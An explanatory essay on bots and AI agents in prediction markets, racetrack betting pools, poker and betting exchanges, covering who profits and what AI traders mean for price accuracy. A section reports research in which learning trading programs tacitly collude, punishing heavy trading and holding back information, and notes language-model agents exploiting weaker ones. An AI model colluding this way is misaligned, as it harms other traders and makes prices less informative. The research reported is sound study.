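Nobody outside an exchange can see who or what operates an account, so researchers guess from its behaviour. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance scholar at the University of San Diego, counts an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an April 2026 analysis for Bloomberg by Silverman, Popper and Patino, applied his definition to two million Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025. The busiest accounts were a small minority but did most of the trading. Bots as a group gained $131 million, and everybody else lost the same amount. Most of the gain went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each, while most bots lost money.

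*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, uses a stricter test. It counts an account as machine-run if, in some month, the account placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 12,685 of 2.35 million accounts (0.5%) met this test. They made 63% of trades but moved only 28% of the money, so their average trade was less than a quarter the size of everyone else's.

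Della Vedova's definition counts an enthusiastic person who makes 1,000 bets in a year as a machine, while Bitquery's misses any program that stops trading at night. When Bitquery timed completed trades instead of orders, the machines' share of the money rose from 28% to 44%, partly because buyers can keep accepting a large standing offer while its owner sleeps.

An AI that researched each question and placed two bets a day would count as a person under both definitions. These figures therefore mostly measure fast, frequent trading, and could stay the same even if AI forecasters took over the slower markets.

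The two analyses also differ on whether bots make money. Bitquery looked at markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026. The accounts it classed as machine-run lost $0.47 million before fees, while everyone else gained $0.77 million. After fees, both groups lost money. Bitquery's definitions and dates differ from Bloomberg's, but its choice of markets may matter more. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of Della Vedova's research, bots on average take their positions more than eight days before a market is decided. Bitquery's markets lasted at most nine days, so they would contain few such positions.

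### Gains from speed and gains from knowledge

Bots make some of their profits without predicting the event. If YES costs 48 cents and NO costs 49, anyone who buys both pays 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, an August 2025 paper cited in Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, estimated that traders earned about $40 million on Polymarket in a year from inconsistent prices. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports that political markets were the most popular for this kind of trading, and that the biggest accounts doing it looked like bots.

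Other profits come from speed. Finance Magnates describes a bot that traded 15-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices and bought whenever Polymarket lagged behind the big crypto exchanges. Its trades made the contract price catch up slightly sooner, but the bot relied only on information that was already public.

Speed matters most when little time is left, and Bitquery's figures fit that.

| Time left until the market settles | Machine-run accounts' share of the money |
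|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 31% |
| An hour to a day | 26% |
| A day to a week | 19% |
| More than a week | 16% |

Fast bots are therefore least common in the markets where human research is most likely to be useful. Research such as phoning a steel supplier is unlikely to help a trader predict Bitcoin's price over the next 15 minutes.

Della Vedova argues that bots' advantage has little to do with forecasting. In the 222 million trades he studied, casual traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots were right 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. The difference in profit came from the prices they paid. A correct bet bought at 50 cents earns 50 cents, while the same bet bought at 85 cents earns 15 cents. Casual traders tended to arrive about three days before a market ended, when prices had already moved. Quantpedia attributes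 about 70% of the bots' advantage to entering earlier and the rest to saving on the spread and placing orders better.

This probably understates the role of knowledge, because entering early isn't profitable in itself. If half of all contracts priced at 50 cents pay out, buying them a week early gains nothing on average. To make money from timing, a bot must buy when the early price is wrong, which takes either some forecasting ability or a counterparty who is overpaying. The abstract of *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, supports the second explanation. In 588 million Polymarket trades, successful traders mostly posted offers and unsuccessful ones accepted them. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

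An AI can also profit by following more questions than a person could. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that the founder of an AI forecasting company had told him its program turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder said the program could not repeat this because it had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were competing for what remained.

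This is one founder's story, and people whose AIs lost their $35 are less likely to tell theirs. It is still a plausible account of how such profits run out. Alexander explains that a skilled human might spend hours finding and modelling a mispriced market, but can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. It can profit by reaching many questions that no good forecaster was working on, even if it forecasts no single question better than the best human would.

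### Traders who don't resemble voters

If only a small group of traders sets prices, it shouldn't matter much whether the rest resemble the public. The 2024 US presidential election is a test case, because critics said prediction markets favoured Donald Trump because their users did. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised records of Kalshi's election trading from October 2024 to election day. The traders didn't resemble the electorate, since 86% were male and half were under 30. But prices favoured Trump because the busiest traders did, even though most of the money traded came from Democratic areas and people who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris.

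On the Brier scale, where lower is better, Kalshi, Polymarket and two other groups of betting prices scored between 0.166 and 0.185 in the national race. The three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states, but it did worse than FiveThirtyEight's model in 24 contests for the House of Representatives, where people had traded less than $250,000 in total.

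The difference in the presidential scores is less impressive than it looks. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whoever wins, while one who gives the winner 58% every day scores about 0.18. The markets gave Trump a slightly better chance than the models did, and Trump won. The battleground states add little evidence, since all seven went the same way and states tend to share polling errors. Results from a single election can't establish that markets are generally better than polls, but they do count against the claim that a market full of young men must produce biased prices.

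The records also show that a few accounts, each with more than 5,000 trades, made up 79% of Kalshi's election volume. All of them would count as bots under Della Vedova's definition. Among traders with more than 100 trades, Crane and Strumpf found no link between the side a trader took and the politics of the area where the trader lived. Results were different on PredictIt, which limited each person to $850 per contract. It scored 0.219 in 2024, and bets in its 2016 presidential market followed people's party registration more closely.

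### If the losing traders learn, delegate or leave

In the Bloomberg analysis, over 100,000 Polymarket accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had gained that much. Those losses go to the market makers, the skilled minority and the fast bots. Traders also pay fees, which came to about $346 million on Polymarket in the year Bitquery studied.

Suppose the people who buy YES learn to stop overpaying, perhaps because they check an AI's forecast first. The earlier example of the engineer, who believes that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 58, gives an estimate of the effect on someone with private information. After a half-spread of 3 cents and Kalshi's taker fee of about 1.7 cents at that price, she keeps about 3.3 cents a contract, so she needs to buy about 1,500 contracts to earn $50.

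If makers no longer gained anything from YES buyers but still lost $5.32 million to NO buyers, they would have to charge every taker another 2.2 cents to break even. The engineer would then keep about 1.1 cents and need about 4,700 contracts to earn her $50. To keep their present profit, makers would have to add 4.1 cents, and she wouldn't trade. These estimates assume that NO buyers keep winning as much as before, which is pessimistic, and that nobody leaves when the spread widens, which is optimistic.

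Delegation could work better for people who know something. Della Vedova found that, among human traders, skill at picking the right side is almost unrelated to skill at getting a good price. The engineer could therefore supply the judgement and let an AI agent handle the trading. The agent could bid 51 cents instead of buying at 53, and watch the market while she is at work. If makers' quotes stayed narrow, more private information would reach the price, because people who now lose their edge through clumsy trading would keep it.

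Most people who delegate their trading, though, will have no information of their own. Their agents would mostly follow the same public forecasts, so they would trade less with each other and make fewer mistakes that others could profit from. Some customers will presumably still tell their agents to back a favourite because they enjoy the bet. They would still subsidise the market, but they would get better prices and lose less.

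People might also leave. Of the accounts that joined Polymarket in February 2026, fewer than 4% were still trading six months later, so Polymarket relies on a constant supply of newcomers. Meanwhile, the share of money traded on Polymarket with no bot on either side fell from about three quarters in September 2025 to just over half in August 2026. If newcomers stopped arriving, bots would have to win money from each other and pay fees on those trades. Many would shut down, which would reduce the losses they impose on makers but also leave fewer offers for anyone else.

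Kalshi's history gives a rough idea of a market without much overpayment. When single-name trading took off in late 2023, takers were not yet biased towards the losing side, and makers still earned 1 to 3 cents a contract. But customers traded only around 300,000 contracts a month, compared with more than 80 million by early 2026. Those 300,000 contracts were spread over about 20 active markets, so each market averaged roughly 500 a day. Even at today's spread, the engineer would have needed all of a market's trading for three days to earn her $50.

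## Computer teams in horse racing, poker and sports betting

In American horse racing, professional teams with forecasting software have bet into the same pools as ordinary racegoers for about two decades, whereas bots have traded on Kalshi and Polymarket for only a few years. The racing industry calls this computer-assisted wagering (CAW). According to *State of the Industry*, an article in the racing newspaper *TDN*, people bet about $11.8 billion on US races in 2025, and the teams accounted for 20–30% of it.

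Very few people control this money. Many of the teams bet through Elite Turf Club, a platform owned by two racetrack operators. According to its 2024 letter to California's racing regulator, *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering*, 12–20 people belong to the club, and each must bet at least $20 million a year.

### How a betting pool sets its odds

At a US racetrack, all bets of one type on a race go into a pool, and nobody quotes a price. The track keeps a fixed share, called the takeout, and the winning bettors split the rest in proportion to how much they bet. If the takeout is 16% and a fifth of the money is on one horse, each dollar on that horse pays 0.84 ÷ 0.2 = $4.20 if it wins. The share of the money on a horse serves as the pool's estimate of its chance of winning.

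The track displays odds while betting is open, but winning bets are paid at the final odds. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* that nobody can make a bet conditional on those final odds. Someone with private information therefore has a reason to wait, because an early bet could reveal it to everyone else. Computer teams are especially good at waiting because their software can recalculate and send hundreds of bets in the last few seconds. Tracks generally define computer-assisted wagering as more than six bets a second.

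Teams also pay less to bet than other people, because betting platforms rebate part of the takeout to their largest customers, whether or not the bets win.

### A discovery that stops paying

Suppose a betting pool of $100,000 pays out 84%, and $20,000 of it is on a horse whose true chance of winning is 28%. A regular who watches the morning workouts has spotted this. Each dollar bet on the horse returns $4.20 if it wins, so she expects to get back 0.28 × $4.20 = $1.18 for every dollar she bets.

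Just before betting closes, a team that also favors the horse, based on its model, bets another $8,000 on it. If the horse wins, the pool will now pay out $90,720 on $28,000 of bets.

| | Before the team's bet | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money on the horse | 20% | 25.9% |
| Payout per dollar if it wins | $4.20 | $3.24 |
| Expected return per dollar on this horse | $1.18 | $0.91 |
| Expected return per dollar on the other horses | $0.76 | $0.82 |

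The odds are now closer to the truth. With a 10% rebate, the team roughly breaks even. The regular gets no rebate, so she expects to lose 9 cents on every dollar, even though she was right about the horse.

The team's forecasting explains only part of this. Without a rebate, the team would have to stop betting at about $4,600, where a dollar on the horse returns exactly a dollar. Forecasting alone can therefore wipe out the regular's 18-cent profit, but she wouldn't lose money without the rebate. Rivalry between teams also matters, because a lone team with the same rebate would earn most by betting only about $3,800, which would leave her a profit of nearly 3 cents.

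The team's bet also hurts only the people who had backed the same horse. Their expected winnings fall by about $5,400, while people who backed other horses gain about $4,800 because they share a bigger pool whenever this horse loses. Ordinary bettors as a group are only half a cent per dollar worse off, so a small average loss can include a large loss for the people who knew something.

### Better odds, with some error left in

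Hanyu and colleagues tested whether late bets carry information, using nearly 900,000 starts in Japanese races from 2004 to 2023. Almost half of the money arrived in the last five minutes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had dropped by 10% in those five minutes returned about 3.4 yen more per 100 yen bet. Earlier drops didn't predict higher returns. Late bettors seem to have had information that the final odds didn't fully reflect. The data don't identify the bettors, though, so some may have been well-informed people without software.

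In US horse racing, people bet too much on outsiders, and late bets tend to reduce this error. *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019) analysed 30,631 races from 2016 to 2018. A dollar on a horse at even odds returned 85 cents on average, but a dollar on a 30-to-1 outsider returned only 63 cents. The overbetting was worse at tracks whose published forecasts exaggerated the outsiders' chances. Late bets went mostly to favourites, but not enough to remove the error.

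Green and colleagues' model suggests that tracks have no reason to let the teams fully close the gap between the returns on favourites and outsiders. Suppose a two-horse race has a 20% takeout, and the favourite has a 60% chance of winning but the crowd splits its money evenly. A dollar bet on the favourite then returns 96 cents on average, and a dollar on the outsider returns 64. The track earns most by giving the teams a rebate of about 13%, and their bets then bring the returns to 87 and 71 cents. A bigger rebate would make the odds more accurate, but the track would keep less of each dollar the teams bet. Green and colleagues estimate that misleading forecasts raise some tracks' income by as much as 25%. They couldn't observe actual rebates, and they rely on press accounts to attribute the late bets to professionals.

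### What other bettors lose

In its letter, Elite Turf Club calculates the cost to other bettors. Suppose the takeout is 20% and teams supply 20% of the pool. If the teams get back 90 cents per dollar instead of 80, everyone else's average loss rises from 20% to 22.5%. The teams would still lose 10% before rebates, so their profit depends on the rebate. An early study gave similar figures. DRF, another racing newspaper, reported that customers of six rebate platforms got back between 90.7% and 98.6% of their bets in 2003, compared with about 80% for a normal pool.

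The best available evidence on actual losses comes from Elite Turf Club, which has a stake in the answer. In BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*, Elite's president, Scott Daruty, says that ordinary customers' returns at the betting site XpressBet fell by 1.6% over ten years. Elite's majority owner also owns XpressBet. Teams were already betting at the start of that period, so the figure leaves out their earlier effect. It could also understate the harm if the customers who lost most quit and dropped out of the average.

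Fees strongly influence how much teams bet. Santa Anita, a California track, gave teams almost no rebate on win bets and kept most of its 15.43% takeout. In the year to June 2025, teams supplied 22.9% of the money across all its pools but only 11.2% of the money in the win pool.

### Limits on the teams

In 2021 the New York Racing Association (NYRA) barred computer teams from betting on the winner in the last few minutes before a race. The teams responded by leaving the win pool altogether, Hegarty (2021) reported in *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs*. They may have moved to other bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. According to TDN's *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*, late money in the pools for such bets rose more sharply in New York than elsewhere, although late money is only a rough measure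 of team betting.

Del Mar and Santa Anita later adopted two-minute cut-offs for their win pools. Daruty says that teams bet $2.64 million on winners at Santa Anita's autumn meeting in 2024 but less than $75,000 a year later. Even with the teams almost gone, the winner's odds fell by at least 10% in the last 30 seconds in 15% of races. Many ordinary people now bet by phone at the last moment, so the odds can swing late without the teams.

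NYRA extended its limits to its other pools in February 2026. During the last minute, teams can send at most six bets a second, though DRF notes that the rule doesn't limit the amounts. DRF's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that an index of late odds changes fell from 5.95 to 2.59. The teams' share of betting dropped from 20–22% to 12–13%, mostly because two of about 20 players left. The remaining players mainly send their bets just before the cut-off.

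That still helps the regular in the example. If the team bets a minute earlier, she can see the payout fall to $3.24 and avoid a bad bet, but her discovery still earns her nothing. NYRA's index measures how much the odds move, not how well they predict the winner, so it can't show whether the odds lost information when the two players left.

Three reports compare racing's *handle*, the total amount bet, with the previous year's: Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* (2026), TDN's *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026) and Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026).

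| NYRA racing in 2026 | Betting by teams | Betting by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February to 28 May | −48.4% | −2.6% |
| Belmont festival (five days) | −44.7% | +12.7% |
| First half of the Saratoga summer meeting | −29% | +6.8% |

Betting on US racing as a whole fell by 3.4%, which makes the first row less discouraging. The other rows are less encouraging than they look, because some team bets may have been relabelled as ordinary ones. Past the Wire asks whether NYRA does this when a team slows to six bets a second. At Saratoga, team betting fell by $27.9 million while betting by everyone else rose by $26.1 million, which is roughly what relabelling would produce. Weather and the quality of the racing also change from year to year.

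### Whether ordinary bettors have left

TDN's *State of the Industry* asserts that the human bettor "has largely left the building". Its evidence is the amount of money bet rather than the number of bettors. Without the computer teams, US betting on horse racing would be about $8 billion, less than a third of its 2003 peak when adjusted for inflation.

Much of that decline could have happened without computers. Green and colleagues found takeouts of 15–21% on simple bets and up to 31% on complicated ones, whereas sports bookmakers typically keep about 9% of winnings. Legal sports betting has spread across the US since 2018. Tracks are also holding fewer races, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. TrueNicks' *Dollars and Sense* (2026) reports that the average amount bet per race day also fell by 2.41% in the first half of 2026. According to TrueNicks' *NTRA Calls for Restoring Full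 Deduction on Winnings* (2026), an industry body blames that year's fall on a new tax rule, under which people can owe tax on their winnings even if they lost just as much.

A rise in total betting can also hide the loss of ordinary customers. When Sam Houston, a track in Texas, let Elite's customers in, its average handle (the amount bet) rose from $122,490 to $212,807, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Sam Houston* (2025). A handful of new accounts could produce that rise even while ordinary customers left. To measure exit, researchers would need to follow individual accounts at tracks with and without teams, and compare customers with the same fees and alternatives.

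### Poker and fantasy contests

Daruty argues that removing the teams wouldn't help ordinary bettors, and compares a pool to a poker table with eight players. If the best player leaves, a weak player loses to the next best. Daruty argues this without measuring it, and overlooks the rebate. In the racing example, a next-best bettor who forecast just as well but got no rebate would stop at $4,600.

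Poker also differs from racing because the cards are random and there is no outside fact to pool knowledge about. Poker can show whether people keep playing against machines, but if they stop, no one else loses knowledge they need.

Machines have been stronger than the best humans at poker for years. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Serious players study with solvers, programs that calculate strategies that are very hard to beat. Poker sites ban bots and look for accounts with identical betting patterns, unnaturally regular timing or very long sessions. But they can't ban someone for having studied, and a player who secretly consults a solver during a hand can look like one who remembers what they studied.

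In 2019 the site partypoker said it had closed 277 bot accounts in a few months and returned about $735,000 to other players. It also blocked software that strong players use to find weak ones by tracking opponents' past hands. Some sites hide players' names to make weak players harder to find. Counts of closed accounts don't show how many bots escaped detection or how many people quit because of bots. Total player numbers don't isolate the effect of bots either, because federal prosecutions led the largest sites to stop serving Americans in 2011, years before any program could beat professionals at no-limit hold'em.

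In daily fantasy contests, people pick line-ups of real athletes and win money if their athletes' statistics beat those of other contestants' line-ups. Software can generate hundreds of line-ups and revise them minutes before a game. The consultancy McKinsey found that 1.3% of contestants won 91% of the profits in the first half of the 2015 baseball season. In 2016 Massachusetts restricted automated tools, capped entries per person and required separate contests for beginners.

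Picking a good line-up takes forecasting, but the contests don't publish a price or probability that others can use, so they too are mainly evidence about participation. Losing to experts plausibly drives beginners away, but McKinsey measured only how concentrated the winnings were. Some states were also challenging the contests' legality at the time, and legal sports betting later gave the same customers an alternative.

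### Bookmakers and exchanges

A bookmaker sets its own odds, so a customer who keeps winning costs it money directly. Bookmakers commonly respond by cutting that customer's maximum bet, sometimes to a few dollars. Green and colleagues contrast this with racetracks, which invite skilled bettors and tax them. In Whelan's model, a bookmaker facing too many insiders stops taking bets from anyone. Limiting individual accounts lets a bookmaker stay open to everyone else.

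When a bookmaker limits a customer's bets, its odds can still reflect some of what that customer knows, if it accepts a small bet and adjusts the odds in response. But a few dollars won't pay for much research, and the limit applies equally to a bot and to a person who has done careful work. Limits also make departures harder to interpret. The bookmaker chose to push these customers out, so their leaving isn't evidence that ordinary customers are leaving.

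On a betting exchange such as Betfair in Britain, customers bet against each other through an order book. The regular could have offered to back her horse at $4.20, and once somebody accepted, no later bet could reduce her payout. Much of the harm in the racing example therefore depends on the pool's rule that everyone gets the final odds. Exchanges also seem to pool information well. *Efficient Market Dynamics* (2024) reviews research in which exchanges forecast more accurately than other kinds of betting market.

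An exchange doesn't lose money when a customer wins, but persistent winners can drain money from the customers it relies on. In June 2011 Betfair began to take up to 60% of the future profits of its most profitable 0.1% of traders. Brown (2014), in *Information in Speculative Markets*, reports that this appears to have driven some of them away, and uses the change as a natural experiment. Betfair's prices should have become worse forecasts after those traders left if they knew things that nobody else did, and stayed as accurate if other traders had the same information. The experiment tests how losing winners affects accuracy, not whether ordinary customers stay longer. Because the charge depends on past profit, it takes as much from someone who finds new facts as from a bot that is merely fast.

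## Whether AI traders can pool information themselves

If people stop trading, their knowledge could still reach prices through AI agents. Someone could tell their agent what they heard at work and let it trade. But the price would pool all the owners' knowledge only if each agent could infer the information behind the other agents' trades.

Galanis tested this skill in a simple LMSR market, where three language-model agents took turns trading on whether a company's quarterly profit would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million, and each fact was equally likely to be a yes or a no. Each agent had £1,000 and privately knew one or two of the facts. Together, the agents always knew enough to settle the question.

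At the first three of the four difficulty levels, each agent knew one fact. At the hardest, each agent knew two facts and was missing a different one.

| Level | The contract pays if | True facts | Ideal price after each agent's first trade | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 75%, 100%, 100% | Almost 100% |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 25%, 50%, 0% | Almost 100% |
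| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 25%, 50%, 100% | 73% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |

At the easy level, the first agent knows of one yes and should move the price to 75%. The second can tell from this price that the first agent's fact is a yes, since a no would have led to 25%. It also has a yes, so it should move the price to 100%. All four contracts are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem rational traders should get them all right.

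The last column comes from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight mostly small or cheap models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The typical market reached the right answer at the two easier levels but made no progress at the hardest. Average results were worse because some markets ended with prices that made the wrong answer look almost certain. The average squared error was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 50% would have scored.

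Letting the agents post public comments didn't improve accuracy, although three honest messages would have been enough to reveal the answer in any of these markets. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and the agents shared more in each of those rounds, even when more trading was to come. They didn't share more after their last trade, when a trader loses nothing by revealing its information. More rounds of trading and summaries of earlier results didn't improve accuracy either.

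More capable agents made money at the expense of weaker ones. Agents lost £46 each on average, whereas with perfect trading each would have earned about £25 from the market maker's subsidy.

### What someone else would have done

The hardest level is a version of a logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's face but their own and must work out whether theirs is dirty. The third agent knows that the first two facts are yeses. The contract pays if the third fact is a no, which makes exactly two yeses, and pays nothing if it is a yes.

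The agent can work out which by asking what the second agent would have done if the third fact were a no. The first agent knows the second and third facts and would have moved the price to zero if both were noes. It left the price at 50%, so at least one is a yes. If the third fact were a no, the second agent would have concluded that the second fact was a yes. It also knew that the first fact was a yes, so it would have moved the price to 100%. It didn't, so the third fact must be a yes and the price should be zero.

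In this chain of reasoning, the third agent must consider what the second would have inferred from the first. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it while trading.

The reasoning also depends on the other agents being competent. Suppose the third agent thinks the second would work out the answer only half the time when in a position to do so. The price staying at 50% is then weaker evidence, and the right final price is 33%. If the third agent puts the second's success rate at one in five, the right price is 44%. A final price near 50% could therefore come from an agent that can't do the reasoning or from one that doubts the others can.

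### Newer models and people

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many markets ended within ten percentage points of the truth, both in this run and for the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of AI capability.

| Level | Best January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
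| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

At the hardest level, the main change was in how markets failed. The share of all markets at that level that ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain fell from 30% in January to 10% in April, while the share ending near 50% rose from 38% to 66%. The newer models lost less money through false confidence, but a price near 50% still gave readers no information about the answer.

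People also struggle with this kind of reasoning. Galanis cites an experiment by Weber (2001) in which almost everyone solved the simplest version of the dirty-faces puzzle, but far fewer solved versions that required more steps. Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of people act rationally in simple games, but only 22% also reason correctly through three further layers of beliefs about each other's rationality. People and AI agents haven't traded in the same four markets, so we can't tell from these results which group pools information better.

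The September 2026 version of Galanis's paper has no results for models released after April, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the failure it reports at the hardest level may already be out of date. There are only eight possible combinations of facts, so an agent that can write and run a short program could check them all. It would still have to judge whether the other agents had done the same.

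Many markets don't need such long chains of reasoning. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss. The programs allocated goods almost as efficiently as human traders, which suggests that a market's rules can account for much of its efficiency. But each program was assigned its own value for the goods in advance, so it didn't need to learn anything from the others, which is the difficult part of pooling information.

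### Traders that learn to hold back

Even agents that could pool their information might earn more by keeping some of it out of the price. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, four AIs with the same information put 80% of it into the price in one round and make $10 each. If together they traded as a single insider would, they would put only 50% into the price and make $12.50 each. This restraint is hard to sustain, because an AI that placed a larger order while the other three held back could make almost $20 that round.

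Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would learn to trade less aggressively without being told to. They simulated a market with several informed traders and a new asset each period. Each trader used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns, and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. The programs couldn't communicate, but they earned more than traders should earn when they compete.

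They did so in two ways, one of which relies on punishment. The programs trade cautiously as long as the last price move was moderate. A large move suggests that somebody traded heavily, so they all trade heavily for a while, which removes the extra profit. This works only if prices show fairly clearly what the others did, which requires little random trading and many investors who trade against price moves without following the news.

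The other is a flaw in learning. If random traders happen to buy at the same time as a program that is buying heavily, the program pays a high price and takes a large loss. It then rates heavy trading as a poor choice and rarely tries it again, so its estimate is never corrected for the bad luck. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps repeating the action until its estimate falls to a realistic level. All the programs end up too cautious, and each profits from the others' caution. Dou and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity", and it appeared in many of the markets where punishment didn't work.

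Both routes made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, and the problem was worse with fewer informed traders. Brown, a finance writer, objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement, while the study's own abstract describes profits made without agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters for whether anybody has broken the law, but the price is less accurate either way.

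These programs were all given the asset's value, so the simulations don't test whether traders can combine different clues. The programs are also much simpler than language models. Better learning methods might remove the flaw that makes programs too cautious, but more capable agents could find the punishment strategy by reasoning instead of trial and error.

It might also take a long time to learn such behaviour by trial and error. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied a different learning method in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly set prices. The programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they had also learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. 50,000 periods take about 14 hours at one decision a second, but 137 years at one a day. Markets on slow questions with few trades therefore seem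 safer from this kind of learning than fast markets in shares or cryptocurrency.

Open entry should also help, because an outsider with the same information can profit by trading on what the others are holding back. But if only two or three companies have that information, no outsider can do this.

### Agents that follow each other

To pool information, agents have to treat price moves as evidence of what others know. But if a price moved only because other agents were following an earlier move, treating that move as evidence makes any error in the price worse.

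*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models a market in which the price changes each period because of random news and traders' reactions to the last price move. Suppose the reaction is as large as a typical piece of news. If the traders are herd-followers, who trade in the same direction as the last move, a fall is followed by another fall 84% of the time, and a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. If the same number of traders bet against the last move instead, a run lasts 1.2 periods on average.

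Both markets have the same volatility and trading volume, so a regulator who monitors only those figures can't tell them apart. The regulator would have to check whether price moves tend to repeat.

In this model, profit-seeking traders join the herd because betting against it loses money. Market makers who earn the spread do trade against it. But if too many traders follow the herd, the market makers all leave at once, and they return only when the number of followers has fallen well below the level at which they left. A payment to market makers widens the range in which the market is stable. A fee that everyone pays doesn't give traders a reason to bet against the herd.

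The model assumes that some agents follow price moves because their designers reward them for it, so it doesn't show that capable AI agents would choose to. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained such agents on almost two years of hourly cryptocurrency prices. These agents had frequent but short spells of heavy losses, because they sold soon after prices fell. But they traded separately and couldn't affect prices, so the experiment can't show how a whole market of them would behave. The price data show little sign of herding from one hour to the next. One hour's price move barely predicted the next, and runs of hourly falls of more than 2% lasted only about 1.1 hours.

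Experiments in which language models affect the price have had mixed results. Galanis reports that Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language-model traders kept an asset close to its real value in a set-up where people reliably create bubbles. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), six agents repeatedly forecast an asset's price, and their forecasts determined the price. Galanis reports that some groups settled on the real value while others produced bubbles, and that advanced models adapted to weaker ones and exploited them. An agent that expects a bubble to continue may profit by joining it, so more capable traders don't necessarily keep prices accurate.

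### Thousands of small questions

The best argument for AI traders is that they could forecast things no person would ever research. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this argument in a 2024 essay that Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes at length. He uses "info finance" to mean starting with something you want to know and designing a market to find it out. Some of these markets would be decision markets, which estimate how well each of two options would turn out if someone chose it.

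Most of the questions worth putting to a market are small. A town might want to know whether a bridge will open on time, or a company might want to know which of two suppliers is more likely to deliver late. A skilled person won't spend a day on such a question to win a few hundred dollars. Buterin argues that AI could make a market informative even if people trade only $10 on it, so there could be millions of such markets.

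Cheaper AI research could greatly reduce how much a market's sponsor has to risk. Suppose research is expected to move an LMSR price from 50% to 80%. The sponsor has to risk losing about $180 to repay $50 of human research, but only about $1.80 if AI does the research for 50 cents.

AI wouldn't drive people out of these markets, because nobody was researching the questions before. It could even give people with private information a place to trade on it. Without AI, there would probably be no market on the bridge and nobody for the council secretary to trade with. The Daily Hodl (2024) reports that Buterin expects many markets to mix AI and human traders, especially when interest in a small question suddenly grows. AI agents could keep a reasonable price on thousands of little-traded questions, and people could trade when they learned something relevant.

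The program that reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi is some evidence that AI can already find mistakes in neglected markets.

### Who would lose the money

Making research cheaper doesn't bring in traders who will lose money to the better informed. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who profit from better analysis. Savers buy shares because companies create wealth over time, while a prediction market only moves money from losers to winners and takes a fee. Gamblers accept losses for the excitement, but they want quick results on subjects they enjoy. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a minor tennis match already under way.

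Without savers or gamblers, a market has only sharps, who don't want to trade only with each other. AI makes sharps cheaper and more numerous, but it doesn't bring in either group. It also makes small questions affordable to research, but nobody would bet on most of them for fun.

Prediction markets have grown dramatically, contrary to the article's forecast. But the single-name markets that grew so quickly on Kalshi are about famous people and companies, which fits the argument that trading goes where people enjoy betting.

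AI agents with private information may not trade on it. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten agents running GPT-5.2 each receive a private signal and can either trade on it or invest elsewhere. In pilot runs, agents told to avoid risk rarely traded, and the researcher left them out of the main experiment. Galanis's agents did trade, but most of the models lost money. An owner with real money at stake would presumably stop funding an agent that kept losing it.

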